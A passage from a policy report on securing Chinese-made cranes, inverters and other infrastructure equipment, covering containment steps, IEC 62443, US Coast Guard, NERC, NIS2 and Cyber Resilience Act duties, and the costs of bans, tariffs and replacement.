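| 7. Keep clean backups, spare controllers and a plan for moving work to other cranes | An outage is shorter, and the port can wait longer for parts | The same as after step 5, but with less harm from each |

The port has to remove the modem before taking the second step, or that step will give a false sense of security. It should leave the emergency modem in the crane's lift, however, if that modem connects to nothing else.

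The third step is the hardest to fit around the port's daily work. A cloud service that reads container numbers has to send text back. The port can put the cameras on a separate network and send the text to the terminal operating system, so that nothing returns to the crane's controllers. A fully automatic crane is more difficult because it has to receive work orders, which a one-way link would block. The port would have to rely on a firewall that lets through only orders in the expected format.

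By the seventh step, a stranger would have great difficulty stopping the crane from outside. The remaining risks are a trusted technician misusing a visit or session, harmful code from the factory or an approved update, and a shortage of parts. The maker has some influence over all three.

### What an IEC 62443 certificate covers

Suppliers often answer questions about security with a certificate under IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for protecting industrial control systems. The standards define four security levels by the kind of attacker that the protections should withstand:

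- Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple methods, general skills and few resources.
- Level 3 covers sophisticated attackers with moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial systems.
- Level 4 covers the same kind of expertise with extensive resources and strong motivation.

An owner divides its site into zones and sets a target security level for each. A controller certified at level 2 can provide the functions that level requires, such as separate user accounts, but the zone reaches level 2 only if the owner switches those functions on and protects the connections around the controller.

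Level 4 covers attacks by a hostile government from outside, but not a maker acting against its own customer. Another part of the standards deals with how a company develops its products, including how it protects its code and signing keys. Auditors can check that the company has these procedures and follows them, which makes it harder for an intruder or a rogue employee to tamper with an update. But management can still approve a harmful update through the proper procedure. A certificate is therefore good evidence against carelessness, which caused most of the weaknesses inspectors have found in these machines, but almost no evidence of what a maker would do under orders. Legal duties to meet such standards have the same gap.

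### The case for a common assessment

Governments and operators assess these risks differently, and one country may reject a device that its neighbour buys. In September 2026 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, published *Everyday Products, Big Risks* (Lubura, 2026), which proposes a common method. Assessors would assess "Digital Strategic Exposure" by looking at the device, the cloud service behind it, the subcontractors, and the countries whose laws apply to them. The proposal is a short opinion article, although news coverage such as IANS's *Chinese‑made devices pose growing security risks to Western infrastructure* (2026) called it a report.

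Lubura sees no reason to ban inverters if the grid operator can prevent mass switching without needing the manufacturer's permission. If the operator cannot, and a mass shutdown could cause a blackout, the manufacturer's country has leverage that, in his view, allies should limit.

He would require different evidence from suppliers in different countries. He argues that an enforceable contract and an independent audit may be enough for an American supplier because courts and independent overseers can hold it to its promises. A Chinese supplier can receive secret demands without effective independent review, so technical tests must show that its access is blocked. He would allow a ban on a particular use only if lesser measures could not contain the risk. According to IANS, the article adds that partners could compare their reasoning without exchanging confidential evidence.

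Lubura's test is better than asking only where a device comes from. A port could apply it to a crane in an afternoon, without guessing about intent, and the result would identify something the port could fix. The lower standard for American suppliers is the weaker part. Lubura himself mentions the faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike that disrupted critical services in many countries, and no contract or court prevented it. If the danger is a mass shutdown, an operator needs to be able to block an honest mistake as well as a hostile order. IANS quotes the article as offering a way to exclude Chinese products "without unnecessarily excluding American technology", so the method assumes part of its conclusion.

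To reach the same answer, assessors in different countries would also need agreed thresholds, such as the most megawatts one company should be able to switch off, or how long a port must be able to run without its supplier. Banbury's experience suggests that the evidence would be expensive too. Assessors can fairly easily show that a firewall blocks a connection, but it is much harder to show that no other connection exists.

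Brookings' *A new risk framework for Chinese technology products and investments* (2026) recommends that the United States target specific risks while keeping benefits such as lower prices. *High-Risk ICT Vendors and Critical Infrastructure* (October 2026), by the London think tank RUSI, compares Germany, Spain and Britain and recommends common European criteria and national bodies with the staff to assess suppliers. Smaller countries would probably gain most from sharing such work, since few of them could staff their own laboratory.

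### Whether containment makes nationality irrelevant

There are good reasons to think that where a maker is based doesn't matter if the owner can block it. Every step taken on the imaginary crane would also be worth taking on a Finnish or Japanese one, because it would protect the crane against thieves who had stolen the builder's passwords. Britain's experience also supports this view. The HCSEC board said that the way most British operators had designed their networks made the flaws in Huawei's equipment harder to exploit.

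The usual objection to these measures is that the owner still depends on the maker for updates, spare parts and expertise. An owner that refuses an update keeps the flaws it would have fixed. The owner can test the update first, but the people who best understand what the firmware should do work for the maker. Even a well-isolated machine wears out and needs parts from the maker, such as a replacement for a failed drive.

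Testing and limiting the equipment still leaves some dependence on its maker, and a maker under a hostile government's orders is more likely to exploit it. How much this matters depends on the equipment. A port with ZPMC cranes can often get firmware, drives and advice from ABB or Siemens, so it depends less on ZPMC. EU customs offices have no such alternative for their scanners, because they cannot repair the machines themselves. Containment is weakest for home inverters. Millions of households will not supervise maintenance sessions or test firmware, so the maker keeps control through its cloud service unless a grid operator or regulator can limit that control for everyone at once. The maker's nationality therefore deserves more weight in buying inverters than in buying cranes.

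Another reason to start with containment is that it is faster. A port can remove a modem and close a maintenance link within weeks, whereas a replacement crane may take two years to arrive and will need the same protection. RUSI therefore recommends that rules on high-risk suppliers complement broader security measures rather than replace them.

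## Security duties placed on operators and manufacturers

Segmenting a crane's network, supervising its maintenance and keeping spare controllers cost money, and an owner that has never suffered an attack may delay them. Governments have therefore begun to require such measures by law. Unlike bans, these laws let owners keep their Chinese-made equipment but make the operator or manufacturer responsible for securing it.

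| Rule | Who must act | Key dates | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard crane directives (US) | Owners and operators of Chinese-made ship-to-shore cranes | Issued February and November 2024; deadlines not public | Coast Guard | Civil fines; limits on operations |
| Coast Guard cybersecurity rule (US) | Port facilities, offshore platforms and US-flagged ships that need a security plan | In force July 2025; plans due July 2027 | Coast Guard | Civil fines; limits on operations |
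| CIP-013 electricity standard (US) | Operators of the larger parts of the high-voltage grid | In force since October 2020 | The grid reliability body NERC and its regional organisations | More than $1.5 million a day for each violation |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Medium-sized and large operators in listed sectors | National laws due October 2024 | National authorities | For the most important operators, a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
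| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Reporting since September 2026; the rest from December 2027 | National market authorities | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| Network and Information Systems Regulations (Britain) | Large operators | In force since May 2018 | Regulators for each sector | Up to £17 million |

### American orders on Chinese-made cranes

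In February 2024 President Biden signed Executive Order 14116, which extended the Coast Guard's powers over harbours to cyber threats. According to GAO (2025), the Coast Guard can now set cybersecurity conditions for ships and waterfront facilities. Operators must report an actual or threatened cyber incident to the FBI, CISA and the local Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer responsible for a harbour's security.

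The same month, the Coast Guard issued Maritime Security Directive 105-4 for owners and operators of ship-to-shore cranes made by Chinese companies. It added requirements that November in Directive 105-5. U.S. Coast Guard's *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-4* (2024) bases the directive on the number of Chinese cranes in American ports, intelligence about China's interest in disrupting infrastructure, and the cranes' built-in remote access. U.S. Coast Guard's *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-5* (2024) gives the same reasons. The public knows very little about what the directives require. To get the text, a crane owner has to ask the Captain of the Port, show a need to know and promise to protect it.

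GAO discloses one requirement of Directive 105-4, to eliminate connections to the internet. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command found that the container-reading feature on ZPMC cranes needs an internet connection, so either the directive allows exceptions or ports have to give up the feature, and outsiders can't tell which.

Keeping the required fixes secret makes sense, because a list would show attackers what to look for on cranes that don't yet have them. But the Coast Guard has not published how many cranes comply, which it could do without revealing any of the fixes.

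The directives don't apply to Finnish or Japanese cranes with the same remote connection. The inspections found mostly ordinary weaknesses, which give little reason to treat Chinese cranes differently. The intelligence about China, which is also secret, gives a stronger reason.

The Maritime Administration's advisories give a fuller idea of what the government wants. The latest, MARAD's *2026-007-Worldwide-Worldwide-Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2026), replaced one from 2025. Professional Mariner's *MarAd advisory* reproduces a version that tells owners of Chinese-made cranes to comply with both directives. It also wants them to:

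- separate the controllers from cameras and other less critical devices
- check periodically that nobody has altered the controllers' programs
- keep offline backups and spare controllers
- admit only cleared service staff, under supervision
- have vendors install updates in person where possible.

An advisory carries no penalty of its own. The advice on updates also replaces one risk with another, because an engineer who visits the crane brings a laptop that could carry malware.

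### The Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule

The Coast Guard's general rule applies whoever made the equipment. Baker and Echols (2025), in *Understanding the Coast Guard’s Cybersecurity Rule*, call it the first enforceable federal framework for cybersecurity on ships and waterfront facilities. U.S. Coast Guard's *Final Rule* (2025) sets out when each duty begins:

- Since 16 July 2025, operators have had to report serious cyber incidents to the National Response Center.
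- By 12 January 2026, they had to train their staff, and they must repeat the training every year.
- By 16 July 2027, they must appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess their networks and submit a cybersecurity plan for approval.

Several requirements in the U.S. Coast Guard's rule *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) address problems that inspectors found on cranes. Operators must change default passwords and separate operational technology from office networks. They must document why any control system allows remote access, and monitor every remote connection by an outside company. They must keep a list of approved hardware, firmware and software and install nothing else, so a port that found an undocumented modem would have to approve it or remove it.

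The rule is weaker on suppliers. An operator must consider cybersecurity when it buys equipment but can still choose the cheapest crane. It must log the maker's remote sessions but doesn't have to open and close each one. It must also arrange for vendors to report flaws without delay, though the rule puts no duty on the vendors themselves.

Ports will rarely have to run penetration tests, because a test is required only when a port renews its plan, and an approved plan lasts five years. A port that gets approval in 2027 may not have to run its first test until 2032. After public comments, the Coast Guard cut the number of required drills from four a year to two and gave operators 24 months instead of 12 to complete the first assessment. It estimates that the rule will cost about $1.2 billion, or $138.7 million a year.

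The maritime security statute sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation. The Captain of the Port can also restrict or suspend a terminal's operations, which is a more serious threat to a large terminal than the fines.

### How ready ports and inspectors are

Nobody can measure compliance with the main duties until the plans arrive in 2027, but the Coast Guard's voluntary tests give some idea of the starting point. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment* reports that 71% of the organisations its teams assessed in 2024 were using default passwords or other default credentials. According to Murray, simple phishing got the teams into operators' systems 53% of the time in 2025. The organisations that ask for a test may not be typical, but the share with default passwords is worth tracking because the rule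 forbids them and the teams already count them.

There are some signs of progress. According to Johnson's *Coast Guard Calls for Better OT Security*, the 2024 report found that "baseline cybersecurity posture has improved". Requests for tests of operational technology rose by 35% in 2025. The new rule or the publicity about cranes may have prompted some of them.

Inspectors will need to check how security tools are configured as well as read the security plan, because a plan that only names a tool doesn't show whether it is set up properly. In 2025 the Coast Guard's teams ran seven missions against networks that had AI security tools. One properly configured tool detected the simulated attack in 30 seconds, while badly configured ones detected nothing.

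The Coast Guard probably does not have enough specialists to enforce the rule. GAO counted 428 facility inspectors but only 55 authorised posts nationwide for the civilian cybersecurity specialists who help them. Before the rule, DHS OIG's *Coast Guard Should Take Additional Steps to Secure the Marine Transportation System* found that the Coast Guard lacked the "authority or training" to enforce standard cybersecurity practices, as quoted in Dark Reading's *DHS Inspector General*. The rule gave the Coast Guard the authority, but training will take longer.

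The inspector general also found that only 36% of eligible organisations had accepted the Coast Guard's free help. Some operators told GAO they might hesitate to let a regulator into their networks. They could become more reluctant now that the Coast Guard can penalise them for what it finds.

Without a reliable count of cyber incidents from before the rule, the Coast Guard may struggle to show whether the rule reduced them. GAO found that the service's list of cyber incidents since July 2019 had more than 190 entries, some of which did not appear to be incidents. Twenty-one recorded only a vulnerability in an email server, and one was labeled "non-incident". The Coast Guard has since begun to improve its procedures, but GAO lists its recommendation as only partially addressed.

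### The supply-chain standard for American utilities

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the high-voltage grid, and a federal regulator, FERC, approves them. NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires utilities to have a written plan for assessing the security risks of new equipment and services. The plan must cover how vendors disclose flaws and incidents, how the utility checks that software is genuine, and how it controls vendors' remote access. A senior manager must reapprove the plan at least every 15 months.

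CIP-013 regulates a utility's purchasing process more than the equipment it chooses. Utilities don't have to renegotiate existing contracts, and auditors don't judge a contract's terms or whether the vendor keeps to them. A utility could ask for control over remote access, fail to get it and buy the equipment anyway. A companion standard, CIP-005, limits the maker more because it requires utilities to be able to see when a vendor is connected and cut the connection.

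These duties apply to control centres and other systems that NERC rates as high or medium impact on the grid. Since April 2026, another standard has required controls on vendors' remote access at low-impact sites, which include many large wind and solar farms. Rooftop inverters connect to local networks outside NERC's authority.

In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen its supply-chain standards within 18 months because FERC saw gaps in how utilities identify, assess and respond to risks from suppliers. After five years, utilities had written the plans that CIP-013 requires, but the standard had not ensured that those plans were good enough.

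### NIS2 and its slow adoption

The EU's NIS2 Directive, which takes effect through national laws, covers ports, airports, railways and electricity companies, generally those with at least 50 employees or a turnover above €10 million. These operators must give authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. National authorities can inspect the most important operators at any time, but normally inspect the others only when they have evidence of a problem.

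Article 21 requires operators to manage the risks from their direct suppliers, including each supplier's vulnerabilities and how it develops its products. Operators must also take account of the EU's joint assessments of whole supply chains, so the January 2026 assessment of detection equipment has some legal force, although its recommendations are not binding. An airport that ignored the finding about unsupervised remote maintenance would have trouble arguing that it had managed the risk.

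Most EU member states missed the deadline of 17 October 2024. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 that November, and in May 2025 it sent a further warning to 19 that had still not reported full adoption. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

There is little evidence yet of what the national laws have changed. The European Commission inspected 12 airports in 2025 under its separate aviation security rules and named cybersecurity among the areas that needed improvement. A group of EU aviation specialists also completed non-binding guidance that year to help countries apply the various cybersecurity rules consistently.

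### The Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 affects most equipment makers only through their customers' contracts, but the Cyber Resilience Act regulates manufacturers directly. The Act covers most products with software and a data connection sold in the EU, including crane controllers, scanners and inverters. Buses come under separate vehicle rules.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable flaws. Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials, and they must fix flaws for at least five years, or longer if customers can reasonably expect to keep using the product. Longer support could help ports a great deal, because they keep a crane's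 drives for a long time.

Manufacturers will check most products themselves. Firewalls, routers and modems face stricter procedures, but industrial controllers and inverters do not. National authorities can test products and order recalls. Importers also have duties, so the authorities can act against a company in their own jurisdiction even if the manufacturer is in China.

Like an IEC 62443 certificate, the act does little to restrain the manufacturer itself. A cloud service that could switch off a million inverters might comply fully if only the manufacturer's own staff could give the command. The act should still make that service harder to break into, which matters because DNV considered a break-in more likely than a manufacturer willingly helping with an attack. For consumer products, the act generally requires automatic security updates by default, with a way to opt out. Home inverters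 will get fixes sooner, but most will also keep an open channel from the manufacturer.

Chinese manufacturers may face conflicting duties. They have to tell European authorities about an exploited flaw within 24 hours, while China's 2021 rule restricts sharing information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations. A company subject to both rules might report late or leave out details. The European duty took effect less than three months ago, so it is too early to know how companies will respond.

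### Britain's operator rules

Britain still relies on regulations it adopted in 2018 under the directive that NIS2 replaced. Large operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report significant incidents within 72 hours. The Department for Transport oversees ports and railways and shares responsibility for aviation with the Civil Aviation Authority. The energy department and the regulator Ofgem oversee electricity.

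The regulations cover an airport only if it has more than 10 million passengers a year, and an electricity generator only if it has at least 2 gigawatts of capacity, which leaves out almost every solar farm. They put no duties on equipment makers. A separate law on consumer products has banned universal default passwords since April 2024, and it probably covers many home inverters, but not cranes or industrial controllers.

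The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to fill some of these gaps. As introduced, it lets regulators impose duties on critical suppliers, requires a first incident report within 24 hours and raises the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also covers companies that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from smart appliances, such as car chargers. That threshold is based on how much power one company can switch, which is also the right way to assess inverters. Many of the bill's duties depend on further regulations.

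### Old equipment, makers' access and small operators

| Rule | Equipment already installed | Remote access by the maker | Small operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard crane directives | Covered if Chinese-made | Internet connections must go; details secret | No exemption made public |
| Coast Guard cybersecurity rule | Covered | Operator must justify and monitor it | Can request a waiver after an assessment |
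| US electricity standards | CIP-013 covers new purchases; other standards cover older systems | Larger operators must be able to see and cut it | Lighter duties; rooftop systems left out |
| NIS2 | Covered | General duty to manage supplier risk | Mostly exempt |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly exempt if sold before 11 December 2027, but reporting applies | Must be secure against outsiders | Protected through duties on the maker |
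| British regulations | Covered | General duty to manage risk | Exempt below the thresholds |

The Cyber Resilience Act will take many years to cover most of the equipment in use. A crane sold in November 2027 could work into the 2050s without having to meet the act's design requirements, unless someone substantially modifies it. NIS2 would still require the port to secure that crane, but the Cyber Resilience Act would not require the manufacturer to keep fixing it. The port should therefore get a promise of long-term updates into the contract before it buys.

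None of these rules limits how many machines one maker can control. Each port or solar farm is responsible for its own connections, and each could pass an inspection while the same company held remote access to all of them. A regulator would have to add up the connections across many sites to see the danger, as DNV tried to do for European inverters.

Size limits make sense for some equipment. The Coast Guard estimates that a penetration test costs a facility's owner about $24,800, which is a minor expense for a container terminal but not for a small river dock. Coast Guard officials in the Ohio Valley told GAO that a cyber incident was relatively unlikely at the smaller companies there, but the Coast Guard no longer assumes this. Under its *33 Code of Federal Regulations, Part 101, Subpart F* (2026), an old waiver granted because the physical risk was low does not exempt an operator from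 the cybersecurity rule. Operators with such waivers must assess their networks and request a new waiver by 16 July 2027.

Exempting the smallest owners works much less well for home inverters. Requiring households to write cybersecurity plans would be unreasonable, so under these rules the manufacturer is usually the only party with any duty to secure the whole fleet of inverters.

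## Bans, tariffs and funding limits, and what they cost

Security duties allow a supplier to stay, but other rules try to keep it out by banning or taxing its products, refusing public money for them, or formally labelling the company a risk.

| Measure | What it applies to | Equipment already installed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inverter listing | New foreign-made models that feed the grid and can communicate remotely | Unaffected | In force since July 2026 |
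| US order on grid equipment | Suppliers linked to countries such as China, after a finding of risk | The government can order its removal | Detailed rules due by 24 December |
| Lithuania's remote-access law | Remote control from hostile countries at sites above 100 kilowatts | Covered | In force |
| US crane duties | Cranes from China | Unaffected | 25% duty applies; 100% duty suspended until January 2027 |
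| US transit funding ban | Vehicle makers based in China or under Chinese control | Unaffected | In force |
| EU funding limit | Inverters from high-risk suppliers | Unaffected | Adopted in 2026 |
| EU Cybersecurity Act revision | Suppliers from countries the EU designates | Could face a phase-out | Proposal |

### The American ban on foreign-made inverters

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List of risky equipment. Products on the list cannot get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before companies can import, advertise or sell them in the United States. The list used to name particular companies, such as Huawei, but has since grown to include whole categories of foreign technology (Badgi, *The FCC Covered List*, 2026). The FCC says the inverter entry applies "regardless of the nationality of the producer", so it bars new models made in Germany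 as well as those made in China. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) nonetheless describes Chinese technology as the widely understood target.

The July definition could have covered power equipment that poses no such risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A revised notice of 20 August (FCC, 2026) limits the ban to inverters that can both supply a utility's network and communicate remotely, by cable or radio. The Pentagon had advised that an inverter with no connection to the grid poses only a local risk. The revision also closed a possible loophole. Another law firm, Stoel Rives, had argued in *It Happened* (2026) that the July ban might not reach inverters at large solar farms if they communicated only by cable.

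Owners can keep using the inverters they have, and companies can keep importing and selling models the FCC had already authorised. The listing would normally have stopped manufacturers from updating the software in those models, but the FCC waived that rule until at least 1 January 2029. In earlier cases, it had reasoned that cutting off security patches would defeat the purpose of a listing. The waiver does not cover hardware changes.

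Under the ban, a Chinese manufacturer keeps its remote access to every inverter it has already sold in the United States and can sell more of the same models. The ban will therefore reduce the risk of a mass shutdown only slowly, as installed inverters wear out and old models go out of production.

An inverter counts as American if it qualifies for a federal manufacturing tax credit, or if it is made in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65% of its component costs, rising to 75% in 2029. Manufacturers of other inverters can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a "conditional approval". They must apply by 1 January 2028, disclose their owners and the origin of every component, and present a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States. Stoel Rives found that the process does not provide for a code audit or for evidence that nobody can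 manipulate the device remotely. A manufacturer could therefore be refused for not planning to manufacture in the United States, however secure its inverter is.

The objections have come mainly from business groups complaining to the regulator. Law360's *FCC Nat'l Security Clampdown Draws Rare Industry Rebukes* treats this as unusual because the same groups have welcomed much of the regulator's other work. No court is known to have suspended the inverter listing.

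### The order on high-voltage equipment

President Trump signed a broader measure, Executive Order 14420, on 26 August. The order, published as the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), applies to equipment including transformers, circuit breakers, batteries, industrial controllers and large inverters. It bans a new purchase if the energy secretary finds that a "Covered Foreign Entity" controls the supplier and that the purchase poses an undue risk. Reed Smith's *Executive Order 14420 Restricts Foreign Equipment in the U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) confirms that the term includes China. The order does not cover local distribution networks, and therefore excludes most home inverters.

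The new order significantly expands the one Trump issued in 2020, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The biggest difference from the FCC's ban is that the energy secretary can require owners to isolate, disconnect or remove equipment they already have. The secretary must first consider the effect on reliability and whether secure replacements are available. The order sets aside no money for replacements. The Energy Department asked for comments by 9 October on installed equipment, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), which gives the order a different number.

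Trabish (2026) reports in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* that power companies supported the order's aim but objected to limits based on geography rather than on what equipment can do. That criticism applies more to the FCC's ban than to the order, which also requires a finding of risk and counts remote access and maintenance services as possible sources of that risk. The detailed rules will determine how much the equipment's function matters. Lawyers expect the order to make power projects more expensive and slower to build, according to Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*.

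### Lithuania's limit on remote control

Lithuania's parliament passed a narrower law in November 2024. It banned remote control of solar farms, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts by companies from countries that Lithuania considers a threat, including China. The law applied to new sites from May 2025 and gave existing ones another year.

This law lets an owner keep a Chinese inverter if the manufacturer can no longer send it commands, so the law is much cheaper than a ban. Unlike the FCC's listing, it covers equipment that is already installed. It also targets the cloud connection that would let one company switch off many sites at once. The law does not remove a harmful function already in the firmware, so owners still need to control updates.

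The main weakness of Lithuania's rule is its threshold. Ten thousand homes with 10-kilowatt systems have as much capacity as a 100-megawatt solar farm, but each home falls far below the limit. Manufacturers usually have their most direct access to small systems like these. Lithuania could extend the rule to them only if someone other than the household, such as the grid operator or a local cloud company, took over the connection.

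### The duties on Chinese cranes

The United States has charged a 25% duty on Chinese ship-to-shore cranes since September 2024, as part of a trade case about technology transfer. After a separate investigation into Chinese dominance of shipping and shipbuilding, the US Trade Representative decided to act in April 2025 and added duties on cranes and other cargo equipment in October (USTR, 2025). The crane duty was 100% and was due to take effect on 9 November 2025, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The government also proposed duties of up to 150% on additional kinds of cargo equipment.

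The 100% duty has never taken effect. The government suspended it for a year under a trade deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then extended the suspension by two months. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension*, reports that the duty could begin on 10 January 2027 unless the government acts again. The suspension does not cover the older 25% duty.

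Port Houston ordered eight ZPMC cranes for about $113 million, or about $14 million each. A 25% duty adds $3.5 million per crane, and a 100% duty would add another $14 million, bringing the total to about $32 million if both applied. A port could then pay a European manufacturer twice ZPMC's price before duties and still save money.

A port that pays the tariff gets a crane with the same controllers and remote connections, but has less money for firewalls and spare parts. The tariff improves security only if it leads the port to buy from another supplier, and the repeated suspensions make that less likely. Because of the two-year wait for delivery, a port that orders a crane today cannot know what tariff it will owe.

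The suspensions also weaken the security argument for the 100% duty. If Chinese cranes were dangerous enough to justify doubling their price, it would be strange to suspend the duty in exchange for trade concessions. The government could reply that the Coast Guard's directives manage the danger in the meantime, but then the duty needs a different justification. The latest extension drew roughly 60 public comments, and some commenters asked the government to consider the equipment tariffs separately from the fees on Chinese ships. Separating them would be sensible because ports could then plan their purchases without following every round of trade talks.

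### Refusing public money

Congress used funding to keep Chinese trains out. A December 2019 law stops transit agencies from spending federal transit money on rail cars or buses from manufacturers based in or controlled by certain countries. It took full effect two years later. Agencies that receive federal repair grants for their rail systems must also certify that they won't buy rail cars from such manufacturers, even with their own money. Federal grants often pay most of the price of a new vehicle, so the law works almost like a ban. However, an agency that already had a rail contract with a manufacturer, as Boston did with CRRC, can buy from it again.

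The law covers a country if the United States classes it as a non-market economy, has put it on a priority list for weak protection of intellectual property, and is monitoring its compliance on that issue. China meets all three criteria. They concern trade and don't address security risks such as a train being stopped remotely, but the same law requires rail agencies to have a process for managing cybersecurity risks.

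In 2026, the European Commission adopted a limit on EU funding for projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers. The limit should affect large solar farms and batteries that depend on public support. It will have much less effect on rooftop solar, because a household that pays for its own panels can still choose any inverter on sale.

### Naming high-risk suppliers in Europe

The EU can also identify suppliers it distrusts without banning them directly. The NIS Cooperation Group's non-binding supply-chain toolbox advises governments to assess suppliers on technical and non-technical grounds, restrict high-risk suppliers in the most critical parts of a system and avoid relying on a single company.

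The EU's experience with telecoms suggests that advice like this works slowly. In January 2020 EU governments agreed on a similar toolbox for 5G networks, under which they were to consider a supplier's links to a foreign government, its ownership and the laws of its home country. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 countries had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers.

In January 2026 the Commission therefore proposed binding powers in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. It could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, and companies based there or under that country's control could become high-risk suppliers. The criteria include laws that make companies report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them, a lack of independent courts or democratic oversight, and evidence of hacking from the country's territory. China's rule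 that companies report flaws within 48 hours closely matches the first criterion.

The proposal covers the same 18 sectors as NIS2, including energy and transport. For each supply chain, the Commission would first identify the assets that matter most. It could then ban high-risk suppliers' components from those assets, restrict remote access or data transfers, or require operators to use several suppliers. Mobile networks would have about three years to remove the banned components. These powers cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

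This design is better than a ban on everything made abroad, because its restrictions depend on both the government behind the supplier and the importance of the component. A port might have to cut the maker's remote connection to a crane but could keep the crane. But designating China would be a major diplomatic decision, and governments that still buy Chinese scanners or inverters would have reason to resist it.

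### Finding other cranes

Few cranes come from outside China. Of the 197 deliveries Van der Poel counted in 2025, Liebherr made 15, and two Finnish companies, Konecranes and Kalmar, together made a little over 10%, or about 20. North America received roughly 20 cranes that year, and Europe and the Mediterranean received 48. The three companies could have supplied all of North America by turning away other customers, but they delivered only about half as many cranes as the two regions received in total.

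Replacing the 209 ZPMC cranes already at American ports would take more than five years, even if every non-Chinese crane built in that time went to the United States. At Port Houston's price, the replacements would cost about $2.9 billion, before any duty or premium for buying elsewhere. This figure is rough because the 209 cranes are of several types.

Waiting for old cranes to wear out would be much cheaper. Van der Poel says cranes usually last 15 to 20 years, so about 10 to 14 of the 209 should need replacing each year. Ports seem to keep their cranes longer, since only 18 of the cranes delivered worldwide in 2025 were reported as replacements. A rule against new Chinese cranes would therefore leave many old ones working into the 2040s, and ports would have to secure them until then.

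The American government has tried to revive crane building at home. In February 2024 the Biden administration announced that PACECO, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui E&S, planned to make cranes in the United States for the first time in about 30 years. The main obstacle is scale. ZPMC delivered almost 140 cranes in 2025, while an American factory that won half of North America's orders would build about ten a year and have to spread the cost of its buildings, tools and engineers over them. Investors also need to know that demand will last, and they can't count on that while the tariff is suspended. The EU's new port strategy mentions export financing for equipment makers, but Van der Poel similarly argues that increasing production in Europe will take much more than funding.

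### Finding other inverters

Estimates of American inverter capacity differ. The day after the ban, Touriño Jacobo (2026) wrote in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* that the country could not make enough to supply its own market. By 7 August the same trade publication had published a forecast from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that American manufacturers could meet demand "at a premium price". Both may be right, since imports of approved models give new factories time to open. European companies such as SMA have been building or expanding plants in the United States (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *How will the FCC inverter ban impact the US solar industry*).

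Europe has established manufacturers too, but they would need to grow quickly. DNV's figures show that SMA, SolarEdge and Fronius, the three largest non-Chinese suppliers it listed, shipped 72 gigawatts of inverters to Europe over nine years, an average of 8 a year. At that rate they would need about 14 years to replace the 114 gigawatts that Huawei shipped in the same period. This probably underestimates how much they could supply, because they were competing with cheaper Chinese products and their factories may have been able to make more than they sold.

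A higher price for inverters also matters less than a higher price for cranes. If inverters account for 5% of the cost of a new solar farm, for example, and a non-Chinese brand costs 40% more, the whole project costs 2% more. Replacing a working inverter adds more cost, because the owner has to buy a second one and pay an electrician to fit it. Buying non-Chinese inverters for new projects is therefore fairly affordable, but removing Chinese ones already installed should be a last resort for systems that nobody can isolate.

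### What replacing Huawei cost

The best-documented example of replacing Chinese suppliers comes from telecoms networks. In December 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion to help mostly small and rural American phone companies remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The phone companies' approved costs came to $4.98 billion. Congress did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024, so for four years many companies had orders to remove equipment but not enough money to do it.

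The British government estimated in 2020 that removing Huawei from 5G networks, together with its earlier restrictions, would cost up to £2 billion and delay the new networks by two to three years. Some of the equipment would have needed replacing by the 2027 removal deadline anyway.

Cranes and inverters differ from phone masts, so these totals can't be applied to them directly. The more useful lesson is that a removal order without money leaves risky equipment running while its owner has little reason to invest in it. This is a particular danger with the new order on grid equipment, which could require utilities to remove transformers and batteries while replacements are scarce. A long deadline, with strict limits on remote access until then, would usually give more security for the money.

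### Chinese retaliation

China responded to the American port measures by charging port fees on US ships and investigating the measures' effects on its own shipping and shipbuilding industries. It has suspended both until 10 January 2027, in step with the American suspension, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of special port fees on U.S. ships* (2026). *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the same pause covers export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 companies. China has also suspended a 24% additional tariff on American goods but kept one of 10%, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026).

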